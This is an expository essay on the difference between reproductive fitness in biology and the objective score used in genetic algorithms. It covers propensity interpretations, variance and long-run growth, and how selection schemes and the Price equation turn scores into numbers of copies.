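# Fitness as reproductive propensity and fitness as an external objective in evolutionary simulations

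## What does "fitness" mean in biology and in an evolutionary algorithm?

In biology, an organism's fitness is its capacity to survive and reproduce in its environment, usually expressed as an expected number of offspring. In evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that solves problems by imitating evolution, fitness is usually a score that a programmer's function gives each candidate solution. The candidates with better scores are used to produce the next round. Here, w denotes reproductive fitness, the expected number of offspring or copies, and f denotes the programmer's objective score. The two are easy to confuse because both are called fitness and they often rise and fall together.

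### The conditions for natural selection

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument for natural selection to three principles. A population will change as long as all three hold: individuals differ in form, physiology and behaviour; individuals with different characteristics survive and reproduce at different rates; and parents resemble their offspring in how much they contribute to future generations.

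Later writers have corrected the last principle, which says that offspring inherit fitness itself. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) gives a counterexample in which height is heritable and tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, but height makes no difference to reproduction in the next. Average height still rises, even though parents did not pass on their fitness. Only the trait has to be heritable. The usual conditions for evolution by natural selection are therefore variation, inheritance, and differences in reproduction that go with the variation.

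Nothing in the list refers to organisms. Lewontin points out that anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, and he describes experiments in which the biologist Spiegelman and his colleagues got molecules to evolve. They mixed the four building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies RNA, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced variants. The experimenters chose what went into the tube but did not grade the molecules, and the variants that copied faster took over the mixture. One variant resisted a chemical that interferes with RNA synthesis. With the chemical present, it doubled every 2.0 minutes, against 4.1 minutes for the original type. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the resistant molecule was fitter only when the chemical was present.

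### Absolute and relative fitness

Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, define absolute fitness as the expected number of surviving offspring over one complete life cycle. That is w. Relative fitness compares w with the average of the population, written w̄, and is the ratio w/w̄. (Population geneticists often write capital W for the absolute number and keep the small letter for the relative one.)

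In a hypothetical meadow of 100 annual plants that reproduce asexually, 80 have smooth leaves and leave an average of two surviving offspring each. The other 20 have hairy leaves, which deter insects, and leave an average of three. The average across all the plants is w̄ = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 offspring.

| Type | Plants this year | w | w/w̄ | Expected plants next year | Expected share next year |
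|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 80 | 2 | 0.91 | 160 | 72.7% |
| Hairy | 20 | 3 | 1.36 | 60 | 27.3% |

A type's expected share in the next generation is its present share multiplied by its relative fitness. For the hairy plants, this is 0.20 × 1.36, or about 27%.

If a dry summer cuts both values of w to a quarter of what they were, 0.5 and 0.75, the ratio between them doesn't change. The hairy plants still rise to 27% of the meadow, but the meadow shrinks from 100 plants to 55. A type can therefore keep increasing its share of a population that is declining towards extinction. Smith and colleagues count this as a key limitation of models that begin from relative fitness, because the modeller fixes the population size and it stays the same however badly the organisms do.

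Because w is an expected value, a high w does not guarantee many descendants. J. B. S. Haldane, one of the founders of population genetics, considered a single mutant with w = 1 + s in a population of constant size where the ordinary type has w = 1. Under some simplifying assumptions, and for small s, the chance that the mutant's line establishes itself is about 2s. With a 5% advantage, the chance is only about one in ten, since bad luck can easily wipe out a handful of individuals. Actual reproduction can therefore differ from expected reproduction, which is why many philosophers call fitness a propensity, a probabilistic disposition that an organism has because of its physical make-up and surroundings. They use this idea to answer the charge that "survival of the fittest" is circular.

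The number of offspring per individual, w, doesn't measure how quickly a type reproduces. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types that reproduce by splitting in two, one faster than the other. Suppose one splits every day and the other every second day. Each individual of either type leaves two offspring, so w = 2 for both, but after ten days one founder of the faster type has 1,024 descendants and one founder of the slower type has 32. Biologists therefore measure growth per unit of time when generations overlap or run at different speeds. Smith and colleagues go further and propose taking birth and death rates as basic and deriving the various measures of fitness from them. For annual plants and most simple computer models, w per generation is enough.

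### The loop of a genetic algorithm

The best-known evolutionary algorithm is the genetic algorithm. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe its basic form. It starts from a random population of "chromosomes", typically strings of 0s and 1s, each of which encodes a candidate solution to some problem. Then it repeats a short loop:

1. Score: compute f for every candidate.
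2. Select: choose parents on the basis of their scores.
3. Copy: make new candidates from the parents.
4. Vary: swap sections between pairs of strings (crossover) and flip a few symbols at random (mutation).

Each pass is a generation. The selection step needs a separate rule, called the selection scheme, to turn scores into numbers of copies. The scheme might discard the lower-scoring half and duplicate the rest, or assign copies in proportion to f.

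Programmers call the function in the scoring step the fitness function. Louis (1997) notes that the name comes from an analogy with biological fitness, and that the function is also called an "evaluation function". The second name is more accurate. Hinton and Nowlan's model, described by Mitchell and Forrest, is an example of such a function in use. Each candidate is a small neural network with 20 possible connections, and each connection is either present, absent, or open for the network to learn. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible settings is correct. Every network gets 1,000 random guesses at its open connections, and f is higher the fewer guesses it needs, ranging from the top score for a network that starts with all 20 correct to the bottom score for one that never finds the answer.

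The surrounding program reads f and copies the networks accordingly, since they cannot copy themselves. Finding the right setting leads to more copies only because Hinton and Nowlan wrote the program that way. If they had reversed the order of the scores, the same loop would have bred networks that never find the answer.

Each candidate in a genetic algorithm also has a w, the expected number of copies that the selection scheme will give it. The scheme determines how w depends on f, so a string with f = 6 need not have six offspring, and may not have more than a string with f = 5.

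### From Spencer to Holland

The two meanings of "fitness" arose about a century apart. *Changes in the concept of "fitness" in evolutionary biology* credits the word's first use as a theoretical term to the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who in 1864 proposed "survival of the fittest" as another name for Darwin's natural selection. According to *Darwinism without populations* (2011), Darwin adopted the phrase at the suggestion of Alfred Russel Wallace, the co-discoverer of natural selection.

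At that time fitness was a qualitative idea. Sober (2001), in *The Two Faces of Fitness*, writes that it meant an organism's vigour, or how well it fitted into its environment, and that it applied to survival rather than to reproductive output. Avoiding predators and building a good nest counted towards fitness, while the peacock's tail, which wins mates, seemed to be a separate topic.

Fitness became a number with the rise of population genetics in the early twentieth century. Haldane and others needed a quantity for their equations, so they assigned each genetic type an expected number of offspring, or an expected share of the next generation, and used these values to work out how the population would change. *Darwinism without populations* describes this as a turn from an ecological understanding of fitness to a statistical one. The statistical approach was much more precise, but it left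 out most of biology. The equations included births and deaths, but no longer how organisms grow, feed and escape their enemies, which leads to those births and deaths.

This meant the concept could be used outside biology. Several computer scientists had already tried to use evolution as an engineering tool in the 1950s and 1960s. John Holland, at the University of Michigan, developed the genetic algorithm in the 1960s and set out its theory in a 1975 book. As *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* explains, population genetics already had a theory that linked genes to population statistics through an arbitrary fitness function given from outside. Holland generalised this scheme to artificial systems, and a programmer could then apply it to almost any problem of finding the best combination of parts.

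Evolutionary algorithms kept most of the mathematics of biological fitness but use the number differently. When a population geneticist assigns w = 3 to hairy plants, w describes reproduction that happens regardless of the number assigned, so the geneticist is wrong if the plants in fact leave two offspring. If a programmer assigns f = 3 to a string, the string's offspring come later, as a result of that number. The programmer can choose an f that suits the purpose badly, but f can't be wrong about how much the candidates reproduce, because it doesn't describe their reproduction.

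### Extrinsic and intrinsic adaptation

Some computer models of evolution do not use f. In 1989 Norman Packard, a physicist who worked on such models, distinguished extrinsic from intrinsic adaptation. Channon and Damper quote his definitions in *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence*. In extrinsic adaptation, evolution "is governed by a specified fitness function", while in intrinsic adaptation it happens automatically through the dynamics of many interacting parts. Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, write that only extrinsic adaptation has an explicitly specified goal. Channon and Damper prefer the terms "artificial" and "natural" selection, and Mitchell and Forrest write of "exogenous" and "endogenous" fitness. The distinction also roughly matches a division between research fields. Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, describes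 evolutionary computation as a method of engineering and artificial life as the study of systems in which replication and selection are themselves emergent.

An early model that Bedau and Packard describe shows how little the intrinsic kind requires. Simulated bugs live on a grid with heaps of food. Each bug moves to whichever neighbouring spot has the most food, eats, and uses some of its stored food with every step. A bug that runs out dies, and one that has saved enough reproduces. Two "genes" can mutate, one setting how much food a bug must save before it reproduces and the other how many offspring it then has. Some settings of these genes will spread and others will vanish, but the program never calculates how good a bug is.

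Two cases with computer programs as the evolving population bring out the contrast more sharply.

Suppose that a programmer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers. The candidates can themselves be programs, as in genetic programming, which *A Genetic Programming Tutorial* describes as an extension of the genetic algorithm. The programmer prepares some jumbled lists, runs every candidate on them, and lets f be the number of lists that come out in order. High scorers go on to the next generation with random changes. Sorting well leads to reproduction only because the programmer has tied the two together. In *Creativity in Evolution*, Taylor discusses a more elaborate version by Hillis, in which the test lists also evolve and gain fitness when the sorting programs fail on them. Hillis obtained better sorters, and obtained them faster, than with fixed lists. The same sorter may now score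 well in one generation and poorly in a later one, but Taylor still classes the experiment as extrinsic, because the programmer specified the game that both populations play and neither can develop a different one.

The other case is Tierra, which the biologist Tom Ray built around 1990. Ray wrote one short program that copies itself, and placed it in the otherwise empty memory of a simulated computer. Every program in memory gets some processor time, copying occasionally goes wrong, and when memory fills up the system deletes programs, broadly the oldest first and those that cause errors sooner. Variants that make more copies of themselves before deletion become common. Ray found that the programs became more efficient, although nobody had written a score for efficiency. Here w exists, and an observer can estimate it by counting copies, but it depends on which other programs share the memory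 and shifts as they change. There is no f to look up. (The separation is not perfectly clean: Channon and Damper see a degree of artificial selection in the deletion rule.)

Is reproductive fitness a special case of an objective score, is an objective score a special case of whatever determines reproductive fitness, or is neither a case of the other? On the first view, Tierra is a genetic algorithm whose objective is to leave many copies. But a sorting program's f is available before anyone decides whether to copy it, while the number of copies a Tierran program leaves is known only after it has run among its neighbours. On the second view, the sorting programs meet the conditions for natural selection, because they vary, inherit and leave different numbers of copies. The scoring function is then part of their environment, much as the inhibiting chemical was for Spiegelman's RNA. Godfrey-Smith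 lends this view some support when he remarks that the division between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology itself. Both views may fail, however, because w is a quantity that every reproducing population has, while f is an instruction that somebody has to write.

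## Is it circular to define fitness by reproduction?

A programmer can say without circularity that high-scoring candidates leave more copies, because f is not itself a count of copies. Reproductive fitness, w, seems to lack this independence, because biologists define it by reproduction and then use it to explain reproduction. Critics have long objected that such an explanation is empty. Philosophers call this the tautology problem, and it runs as follows:

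1. Some types of organism spread through a population because they are fitter than others.
2. To be fitter is to leave more offspring.
3. Therefore some types leave more offspring because they leave more offspring.

Ramsey and Pence, in *Fitness*, cite versions of the circularity argument by Samuel Butler in 1879 and Karl Popper in 1974, and add that creationists still use it. The argument works if fitness means the number of offspring that an organism actually has. That definition also removes the difference between selection and genetic drift, which is change in a population's make-up through chance differences in survival and reproduction. Organisms that had more offspring by luck would be fitter by definition, so their success would count as selection.

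### Fitness as a disposition

Robert Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, rejected the second step. They argued that fitness is a propensity to survive and reproduce, so an organism can be fit even if it dies without offspring, just as a grain of salt is soluble even if it never touches water.

Mills and Beatty used the philosopher Michael Scriven's example of identical twins who are standing together in a forest when lightning kills one of them. The other survives and has children. The twins had the same bodies and the same surroundings, so nothing about them explains why only one reproduced, yet measuring fitness by number of offspring would make the survivor far fitter. On the propensity interpretation, they were equally fit and only one reproduced because of chance.

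To turn the propensity into a number, Brandon used the probabilities of leaving no offspring, one offspring, two, and so on. If P(k) is the probability of leaving exactly k offspring, then

w = Σ k × P(k), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Suppose a wildebeest has a 0.3 chance of leaving no calves, 0.2 of leaving one, 0.3 of leaving two and 0.2 of leaving three. Its fitness is 0 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.4. The animal will actually leave a whole number of calves, but 1.4 is roughly the average it would leave if, as Sober puts it, it could live its life again and again in identical circumstances.

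"The fitter type leaves more offspring" can now be false in any particular case, so it is no longer a tautology, but it is still not very informative. Brandon's version, which he called the principle of natural selection, states that if one organism is better adapted than another to their environment, it will probably have more offspring. *Fitness and Explanation* (1988) quotes his admission that this principle "has no biological content", although he thought it the most important part of the theory. The biological content is in particular claims, such as the claim that hairy leaves raise w from 2 to 3 in a certain meadow by deterring insects. A botanist could test that claim by keeping the insects out. Similarly, "this glass is fragile because its wall is thin" explains more than "fragile glasses tend to break".

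In *The Conceptual Foundation of the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, Mayne sets out the minimum that a defender of this view has to accept. First, the probabilities must be objective, because a biologist's confidence that a wildebeest will reproduce doesn't explain how many calves it has. Second, there must be a causal link, so that changing an organism's physical properties can change its chances of leaving offspring. Mayne argues that the view doesn't require indeterminism in physics, because facts about what would happen in other circumstances are enough.

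This last point matters for simulations, since a computer's "random" numbers usually come from a fixed rule and a starting value. Once that value is set, a run of a world like Tierra can have only one outcome. But an experimenter can restart the same program among the same neighbours with a thousand different starting values and count its copies each time. The average is an estimate of the program's w. Field biologists can't rerun an organism's life this way, and Ramsey and Pence note that they would have to observe many similar organisms, ideally clones, in similar environments before they could be confident about the fitness of one.

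### Equal averages, unequal growth

The formula reduces a probability distribution to its average, and two types with the same average can do very differently. In a standard example, every member of type A leaves two offspring each year and then dies. Every member of type B leaves one offspring in a year of bad weather and three in a year of good weather. Good and bad years are equally likely, so w = 2 for both types.

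After ten years, A has grown 2¹⁰ = 1,024-fold. If B has had five good years and five bad ones, it has grown 3⁵ × 1⁵ = 243-fold, less than a quarter as much. The order of the years makes no difference. Other decades are possible, of course:

| Good years out of ten | Chance | Growth of B | Growth of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 17% | 27-fold at most | 1,024-fold |
| 4 | 21% | 81-fold | 1,024-fold |
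| 5 | 25% | 243-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 6 | 21% | 729-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 7 or more | 17% | 2,187-fold at least | 1,024-fold |

B falls behind in about 83% of decades, yet its expected growth, averaged over all possible decades, is also 1,024-fold. A few very good decades raise the average, with growth reaching 59,049-fold if all ten years are good.

Growth multiplies from year to year, so the average that describes a typical run is the geometric mean, which for n numbers is the nth root of their product. A's geometric mean is 2, and B's is √(1 × 3), or about 1.73. Raising √3 to the tenth power gives the 243.

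Sober gives a harsher case, in which a population of ten has an even chance each year of tripling or dying out. After three years its expected size is 33.75, equivalent to growth of 50% a year, but it has a seven in eight chance of being extinct and a one in eight chance of numbering 270. Richard Lewontin and Dan Cohen had warned ecologists about this problem in 1969, describing a population whose expected size rises by 2% a year even though it is virtually certain to go extinct in the long run.

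### Luck within a generation

B does badly because all its members have their bad years together. If each individual tossed its own coin, a thousand of them would leave about 2,000 offspring in any year, and the good and bad luck would nearly cancel out. The population geneticist John Gillespie worked out in the 1970s what remains of the disadvantage. He proposed that, where luck varies between individuals of the same generation, a type's fitness is approximately

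mean number of offspring − σ²/N

Here σ² is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and N is the number of individuals in the whole population. (Where luck varies between generations, as it does for B, the corresponding formula is the mean minus σ²/2. This approximates the geometric mean and is reliable only for means close to one.)

Gillespie's example is a bird that lays ten eggs. Any nest has a 10% chance of escaping predators. Whether the bird puts all the eggs in one nest or divides them between two, an average of one chick survives. But the bird has a 90% chance of losing all the eggs with one nest, compared with 81% with two.

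| Strategy | Mean | Variance | Corrected fitness, N = 100 | Corrected fitness, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten eggs in one nest | 1 | 9 | 0.910 | 0.9991 |
| Five eggs in each of two nests | 1 | 4.5 | 0.955 | 0.9996 |

Two nests are better, but the advantage almost disappears in a large population.

It is odd that N appears here, since the number of other birds in the forest need not affect what happens at this nest. Sober illustrates this with four cows in the four corners of a large pasture. Two of them, of type A, have two calves each. The other two, of type C, each have either one calf or three, depending on the cow's own coin toss. The expected number of calves is four for each type, but the expected share of A in the next generation is 51.7%.

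The difference comes from dividing by the total. If the C cows are lucky and have six calves, their share rises from 50% to 60%, a gain of 10 percentage points. If they are unlucky and have two, it falls to 33%, a loss of 17 points. In a larger herd, the same two cows would hardly affect the total, so gains and losses would be closer to equal.

Sober concludes that when fitness has to reflect this kind of variance, it is not a propensity of the organism. One could subtract σ²/N from a coin's probability of landing heads, where N is the number of coins in some collection, but nobody would call the result a disposition of the coin. He calls such fitness "holistic" because it partly reflects the size of a population that may have no influence on the organism.

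### One generation or many

In 1989 Beatty and Finsen (formerly Susan Mills), two founders of the propensity interpretation, criticized their own definition of fitness. They questioned both its use of an expected value and its limit of one generation. They argued that variance also matters, and that in some cases so does skew, the lopsidedness of the distribution.

Brandon responded in 1990 by subtracting a correction from the expected number of offspring. The correction depends on the variance and the environment, and he left its exact form open. Pence and Ramsey (2013), in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, object that this replaces one definition with an endless family of them. Brandon's definition also still counts only the next generation. Some fruit flies carry a mutation that leaves their number of offspring unchanged but makes all the offspring sterile.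 Counting grandchildren would account for that mutation, but in other species the sterility appears dozens of generations later.

Sober adds a case in which nobody is sterile. One female has five sons and five daughters, and another has ten daughters. Both have ten offspring, so w is the same. But every child has one father and one mother, so members of the rarer sex have more children on average. If males are scarce, the mother with sons will have more grandchildren. Counting only offspring would miss this effect, which the biologist Ronald Fisher used to explain sex ratios.

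Biologists and philosophers disagree about how far ahead fitness should count descendants. The geneticist John Thoday proposed the probability of leaving descendants after a very long time, such as 10⁸ years. Brandon objected that selection works generation by generation and has no foresight, which is true but doesn't rule out a long-term measure. Pence and Ramsey compare such a measure to the half-life of uranium, which physicists define by what will happen over a very long time, even though the decay of the atoms doesn't depend on the future. Sober sees no need to choose between short and long periods. One baby may be more likely than another to reach the age of 20 and less likely to reach 60, without contradiction.

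Pence and Ramsey themselves want a single definition that covers every case. They consider all the possible futures of an organism's line of descent. If n(t) is the number of descendants alive at time t, and E stands for the probability-weighted average over those futures, their definition is

long-run fitness = exp( limit, as t → ∞, of (1/t) × E[ln n(t)] )

For type A, ln n(t) grows by ln 2 every year, so its fitness is 2. For type B, it grows on average by half of ln 1 plus half of ln 3, or 0.55 a year, so its fitness is exp(0.55), or 1.73. The definition therefore ranks A above B without a separate correction for variance. Because it measures growth per unit of time rather than per generation, it also favours organisms that breed earlier. Over a single generation with little variance, it reduces to Brandon's original formula.

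Pence and Ramsey's definition rests on demanding assumptions. A line of descent must always have some chance of surviving, which they admit is unrealistic. Population size must not fluctuate chaotically, and selection must not depend on crowding. The assumption about crowding excludes many cases. In a world of limited size, such as the memory in Tierra, no line can grow forever, so every surviving line has a long-run growth rate of 1, whatever its traits. Pence and Ramsey refer readers to adaptive dynamics, a branch of mathematical biology that accounts for crowding and evaluates a type by whether it can invade an established population while the type is still rare.

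Mayne describes a different approach, which Marshall Abrams took in 2009. The researcher first picks a period, and A is fitter than B over that period if A is more likely to increase its share of the population. In the weather example, the two types are equally fit over one year, since each has an even chance of gaining on the other. Over two years A gains with probability 3/4, and over ten years with probability 0.83. Because the ranking depends on the period, the researcher has to state the period.

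Mayne thinks biologists can accept several measures of fitness, as long as all of them are based on the propensities of individual organisms to survive and reproduce. This seems right as a response to the charge of circularity, which is about what fitness is, because the disagreements over variance and time are about how to summarise it.

### Is fitness a cause?

Philosophers known as statisticalists think the problem is more fundamental. Mohan Matthen and André Ariew argued in 2002 that the propensity interpretation conflates two ideas. "Vernacular" fitness is the general notion of being better equipped than one's rivals. "Predictive" fitness is the number that population geneticists put into their equations. That number may be high in one population because of a sex-ratio strategy and in another because of parental care. They argue that saying higher fitness caused the success in both cases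 misses what actually happened. Denis Walsh holds that a distribution of fitness "explains but does not cause population change". On this view, a fitness value is like an entry in a life-insurance table, which predicts deaths but does not cause them.

Gillespie's N, the population size, gave the statisticalists further support. In 2009 Ariew and Zachary Ernst pointed out that population size can influence whether a trait becomes more common, but is not a causal property of any individual in the population. They took such cases to be counterexamples to the propensity interpretation.

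Ramsey, in *Much Ado About ‘N’othing*, a paper forthcoming in *The Journal of Philosophy*, replies that this argument confuses numbers with shares. Suppose a jar holds 90 pennies and ten dimes, and someone adds one of each every day. After 100 days it holds 190 pennies and 110 dimes. The dimes' share has risen from 10% to 37%, but they have had no advantage, because both kinds grew by one coin a day. The dimes' share, unlike the rate at which someone adds them, depends on what else is in the jar.

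Ramsey illustrates the same point with a drinking glass. Its fragility could be measured by the number of shards it is expected to produce over ten years. If the glass is an extremely rare colour, breaking it will noticeably change the proportion of shards of that colour in the world, but other shards do not affect how fragile the glass is. On this reading, Gillespie's formula has a causal part, the expected number of offspring, and an arithmetical part, σ²/N, which converts numbers into shares, and philosophers mistook a relative fitness formula for an absolute fitness one.

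This reply succeeds against the argument from population size. Sober had already granted the main step, which is that if fitness only has to predict the expected number of C calves, the mean is enough and neither the variance nor N is needed. N comes in because he chose to make fitness predict shares.

Ramsey goes further and claims that variance never lowers fitness, though he accepted that it can in his 2013 paper with Pence. He now argues that comparing "always 2" with "1 or 3" is unfair where growth is multiplicative, because it matches their arithmetic means instead of their geometric means. A fair comparison would be between "always 2" and "1 or 4", which both have a geometric mean of 2. If the second type has five years of 1 and five years of 4, both types grow 1,024-fold over the ten years.

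The arithmetic is correct, but the original formula is still wrong. It gives "1 or 4" a fitness of 2.5, so "1 or 4" should beat "always 2", but in a typical decade it doesn't. Ramsey also agrees that A is fitter than B, although the formula gives both a fitness of 2. If we measure fitness by the geometric mean, we don't need to subtract anything further for variance. But spreading out the good and bad years around the same arithmetic mean still lowers the geometric mean, and that is all most biologists are claiming when they call variance a disadvantage.

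An organism's fitness can still depend on its neighbours. Ramsey describes salamanders that come in several colour types. Birds get better at spotting a type the more often they meet it, so they eat a disproportionate number of the common type. A rare salamander therefore has a higher w, but only because the birds learn. The cows in their separate corners have no similar causal connection.

The statisticalists' other argument, that many different causes can produce the same fitness value, does not depend on N. Fragility can also have different causes, since one glass may be fragile because it is thin and another because of its shape, yet we still say that a glass broke because it was fragile. Mayne's test for causation is whether changing the physical properties behind fitness would change the probabilities of leaving offspring. Hairs on a leaf pass this test. A statisticalist can accept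 this and reply that the hairs and the insects are the causes, while w only summarises their effects. Godfrey-Smith likewise explains selection by the contributions that traits make to actual reproduction, without using propensities. The remaining dispute is whether the summary itself should be called a cause. Either way, a trait such as hairy leaves explains the offspring, so the tautology problem does not return.

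### An environment and a distribution, but no goal

The value of w depends on the environment, as Spiegelman's chemical-resistant RNA showed. The environment includes other members of the population wherever they affect an organism's chances. Defining w also requires a probability distribution over numbers of offspring and a period over which to count them.

Fitness as a reproductive propensity does not need a goal. Ramsey's glass has an expected number of shards, calculated in the same way as an expected number of offspring, and nobody supposes that the glass is trying to break or that its purpose is to break. Similarly, a high w means that many offspring are likely, without implying that anyone or anything wants them.

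In 2004, Frédéric Bouchard and Alex Rosenberg proposed a rival definition, on which one organism is fitter than another if its traits more fully solve the "design problems" set by the environment. This seems to reintroduce a standard of success, but whether that standard is independent of reproduction depends on how a biologist decides what the problems are. If avoiding insects counts as a problem because plants that fail at it leave fewer offspring, the definition still relies on reproduction. A biologist could instead list the problems without regard to reproduction and grade each plant on how well it solves them. The grade would then be an objective score, f, and whether plants with high grades leave more offspring would be a separate question.

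## How does an objective score become reproductive success?

Every candidate in a genetic algorithm has an objective score, f, and a reproductive fitness, w, and the selection scheme determines how f affects w. Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, notes that computer scientists who call the score "fitness" no longer have a word for a candidate's reproductive contribution, so he keeps "fitness" for w and calls f the objective function. Dang, Eremeev and Lehre (2019), in *Runtime Analysis of Fitness-Proportionate Selection on Linear Functions*, call the expected number of times that an algorithm selects an individual its "reproductive rate", which is also w. A programmer who knows the scores and the selection scheme can calculate w exactly, whereas a botanist has to estimate it from observations.

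### Four candidates and three selection schemes

Suppose four candidates score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the program makes four copies per generation. The population stays the same size, so the average w is 1.

Under proportional selection, the program draws a parent four times, and a candidate's chance in each draw is its share of the total score. The total is 10, so the best candidate has a 4/10 chance in each draw and is copied 1.6 times on average.

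In a two-way tournament, the program picks two candidates at random and copies the one with the higher score. If it draws with replacement, a candidate can be paired with itself, and there are 16 equally likely ordered pairs. The candidate with f = 4 wins seven of them, and the others win five, three and one. Each generation has four tournaments, so the best candidate's expected number of copies is 4 × 7/16 = 1.75.

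Truncation selection discards the candidates below some cut-off. Here it copies each member of the top half twice.

| Selection scheme | w if f = 1 | w if f = 2 | w if f = 3 | w if f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Two-way tournament | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Truncation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Proportional, with 100 added to every score | 0.985 | 0.995 | 1.005 | 1.015 |

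The last row shows what happens if the programmer adds 100 to every score. The order of the candidates and the gaps between them stay the same, but proportional selection depends on the ratios between scores. The best candidate used to score four times as much as the worst and now scores only 3% more, so selection almost stops. Tournament and truncation selection use only the order of the scores, so their rows would not change.

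A successful run weakens proportional selection much as adding 100 does, because once the poor candidates have gone, the remaining scores are close together in ratio. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, derive formulas for how long the best candidate takes to fill a population by copying alone. With 256 candidates whose scores are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, their formulas give about 1,400 generations for proportional selection and about ten for two-way tournaments.

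The number of copies a candidate actually gets still depends on luck. With four independent draws, proportional selection misses the best candidate 13% of the time, and tournaments miss it 10% of the time. Programmers can reduce this luck without changing w. Goldberg and Deb also describe stochastic universal selection, in which the program spins a wheel once. The wheel's slots are sized according to the scores, and evenly spaced markers around the rim select the candidates to copy. A candidate with w = 1.6 then always gets one or two copies.

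A candidate's w also depends on the other candidates. If two newcomers with f = 5 replace the two weakest candidates, the candidate with f = 4 drops from 1.75 expected copies to 0.75 under tournaments, and from two to none under truncation. Under proportional selection, its w also falls, from 1.6 to 0.94, but remains 4/3 that of the candidate with f = 3. Altenberg therefore classes tournaments and truncation as frequency-dependent selection, in which relative success varies with the make-up of the population, as it does for the salamanders that birds hunt by colour.

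### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that divides any change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to differences between parents and offspring. Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami (2014), in *Is information a selectable trait?*, write it in this form:

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

- z is any measurable property of an individual, such as its height or its objective score. z̄ is the average of z among the parents, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from the parents to their offspring.
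- w is the number of offspring that a parent leaves, and w̄ is the average of w.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is the average of w × z minus w̄ × z̄. It is positive if parents with a high z tend to leave more offspring.
- Δz is the average z of one parent's offspring minus that parent's own z.
- E means the average over all parents, so E(w × Δz) gives more weight to parents with more offspring.

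The equation follows from the definition of an average. Each parent contributes w offspring whose average is z + Δz, so the average among all offspring is E(w × (z + Δz)) / w̄. Subtracting z̄ and multiplying by w̄ gives the two terms on the right.

For the four candidates, let z be the score f. Before mutation and crossover, each copy is identical to its parent, so Δz = 0 and only the covariance remains. Under proportional selection, the products w × f are 0.4, 1.6, 3.6 and 6.4, which average 3.0. Subtracting the product of the mean w and mean f, 1 × 2.5, leaves a rise of 0.5 in the mean score. The table gives the rise for each scheme and the best score's share after three generations of copying, in a large population where each score starts at 25%.

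| Selection scheme | Rise in mean score in one generation | Share of the best score after three |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.5 | 64% |
| Two-way tournament | 0.625 | 90% |
| Truncation | 1.0 | 100% |
| Proportional, with 100 added to every score | 0.012 | 26% |

(Under proportional selection, the rise equals the variance of the scores divided by their mean, 1.25/2.5 before the shift and 1.25/102.5 after it. This is a version of Fisher's theorem.)

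These rises are expected values because they are calculated from expected numbers of copies. The same equation gives the actual rise when applied to the actual numbers of copies in a particular run.

The second term covers the effects of mutation and crossover. If mutation lowers the copies' scores by an average of 0.6, the mean score falls by 0.1 under proportional selection, rises by 0.025 under tournaments and rises by 0.4 under truncation, even though the objective function and the mutations are the same in all three cases. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) proposes using this division to monitor how much of a running algorithm's progress comes from selection and how much from variation operators such as mutation and crossover.

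The equation covers only one generation at a time. As *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) points out, the equation's most abstract form doesn't contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds of selection. That requires knowing what the offspring will be like, how they will score and how many copies they will get.

### Why high-scoring parents are not enough

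Altenberg used Price's result to work out when a genetic algorithm does better than random search. Many researchers had thought Holland's Schema Theorem settled this. A schema is a pattern such as 1\*\*0, in which each asterisk can stand for any symbol. According to the theorem, patterns with above-average fitness become more common if they are short enough for crossover to leave them mostly intact.

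Altenberg objected that the spread of good patterns doesn't imply that new candidates will be any better. He imagined a "needle in a haystack" problem, where one string, the needle, has a high score and all the others have the same low score. Once the population contains the needle, selection makes more copies of it, and the patterns within it spread as the schema theorem predicts. But crossover between the needle and other strings mostly produces low-scoring strings, so the search is no better than guessing even though the theorem holds.

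In the example of the four candidates, truncation raises the mean score of the copies from 2.5 to 3.5. If the variation operators then scramble the copies so thoroughly that offspring average 2.5 whatever their parents scored, the second term of the Price equation is −1.0 and the whole gain is lost. If offspring keep half of their parents' distance from the old average, their mean is 3.0. Selection contributes +1.0 in both cases, so the outcome depends on how well parents' scores predict those of their offspring.

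Even a rising mean doesn't guarantee that the algorithm finds anything new, since perfect copying would raise the mean to 4 and then stop. Altenberg therefore looked at the share of offspring above a threshold, which could be the best score so far. His result can be written as

share above the threshold = R + B + Cov(b, w/w̄)

R is the chance that a random guess exceeds the threshold. For a given pair of parents, b is the chance that their offspring exceeds it, minus R. B is the average of b before selection. The algorithm beats random search only if B and the covariance add up to more than zero. Selection can help only through the covariance, by giving more copies to parents that are more likely than others to have exceptional offspring. (Altenberg derived this for w and did not analyse the step from f to w, but Price's equation applies to any property, including f.)

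Altenberg argued that these terms can be positive only if the variation operators contain some "knowledge" of the objective function, whether or not the programmer put it there deliberately. One of his examples is a function of two variables with more than 500 separate peaks in the region he considers. A mutation operator that makes only small changes would leave a population stuck on one of them. But the peaks are regularly spaced, so letting mutation also jump by the distance between them leaves very few traps, without any change to the objective function.

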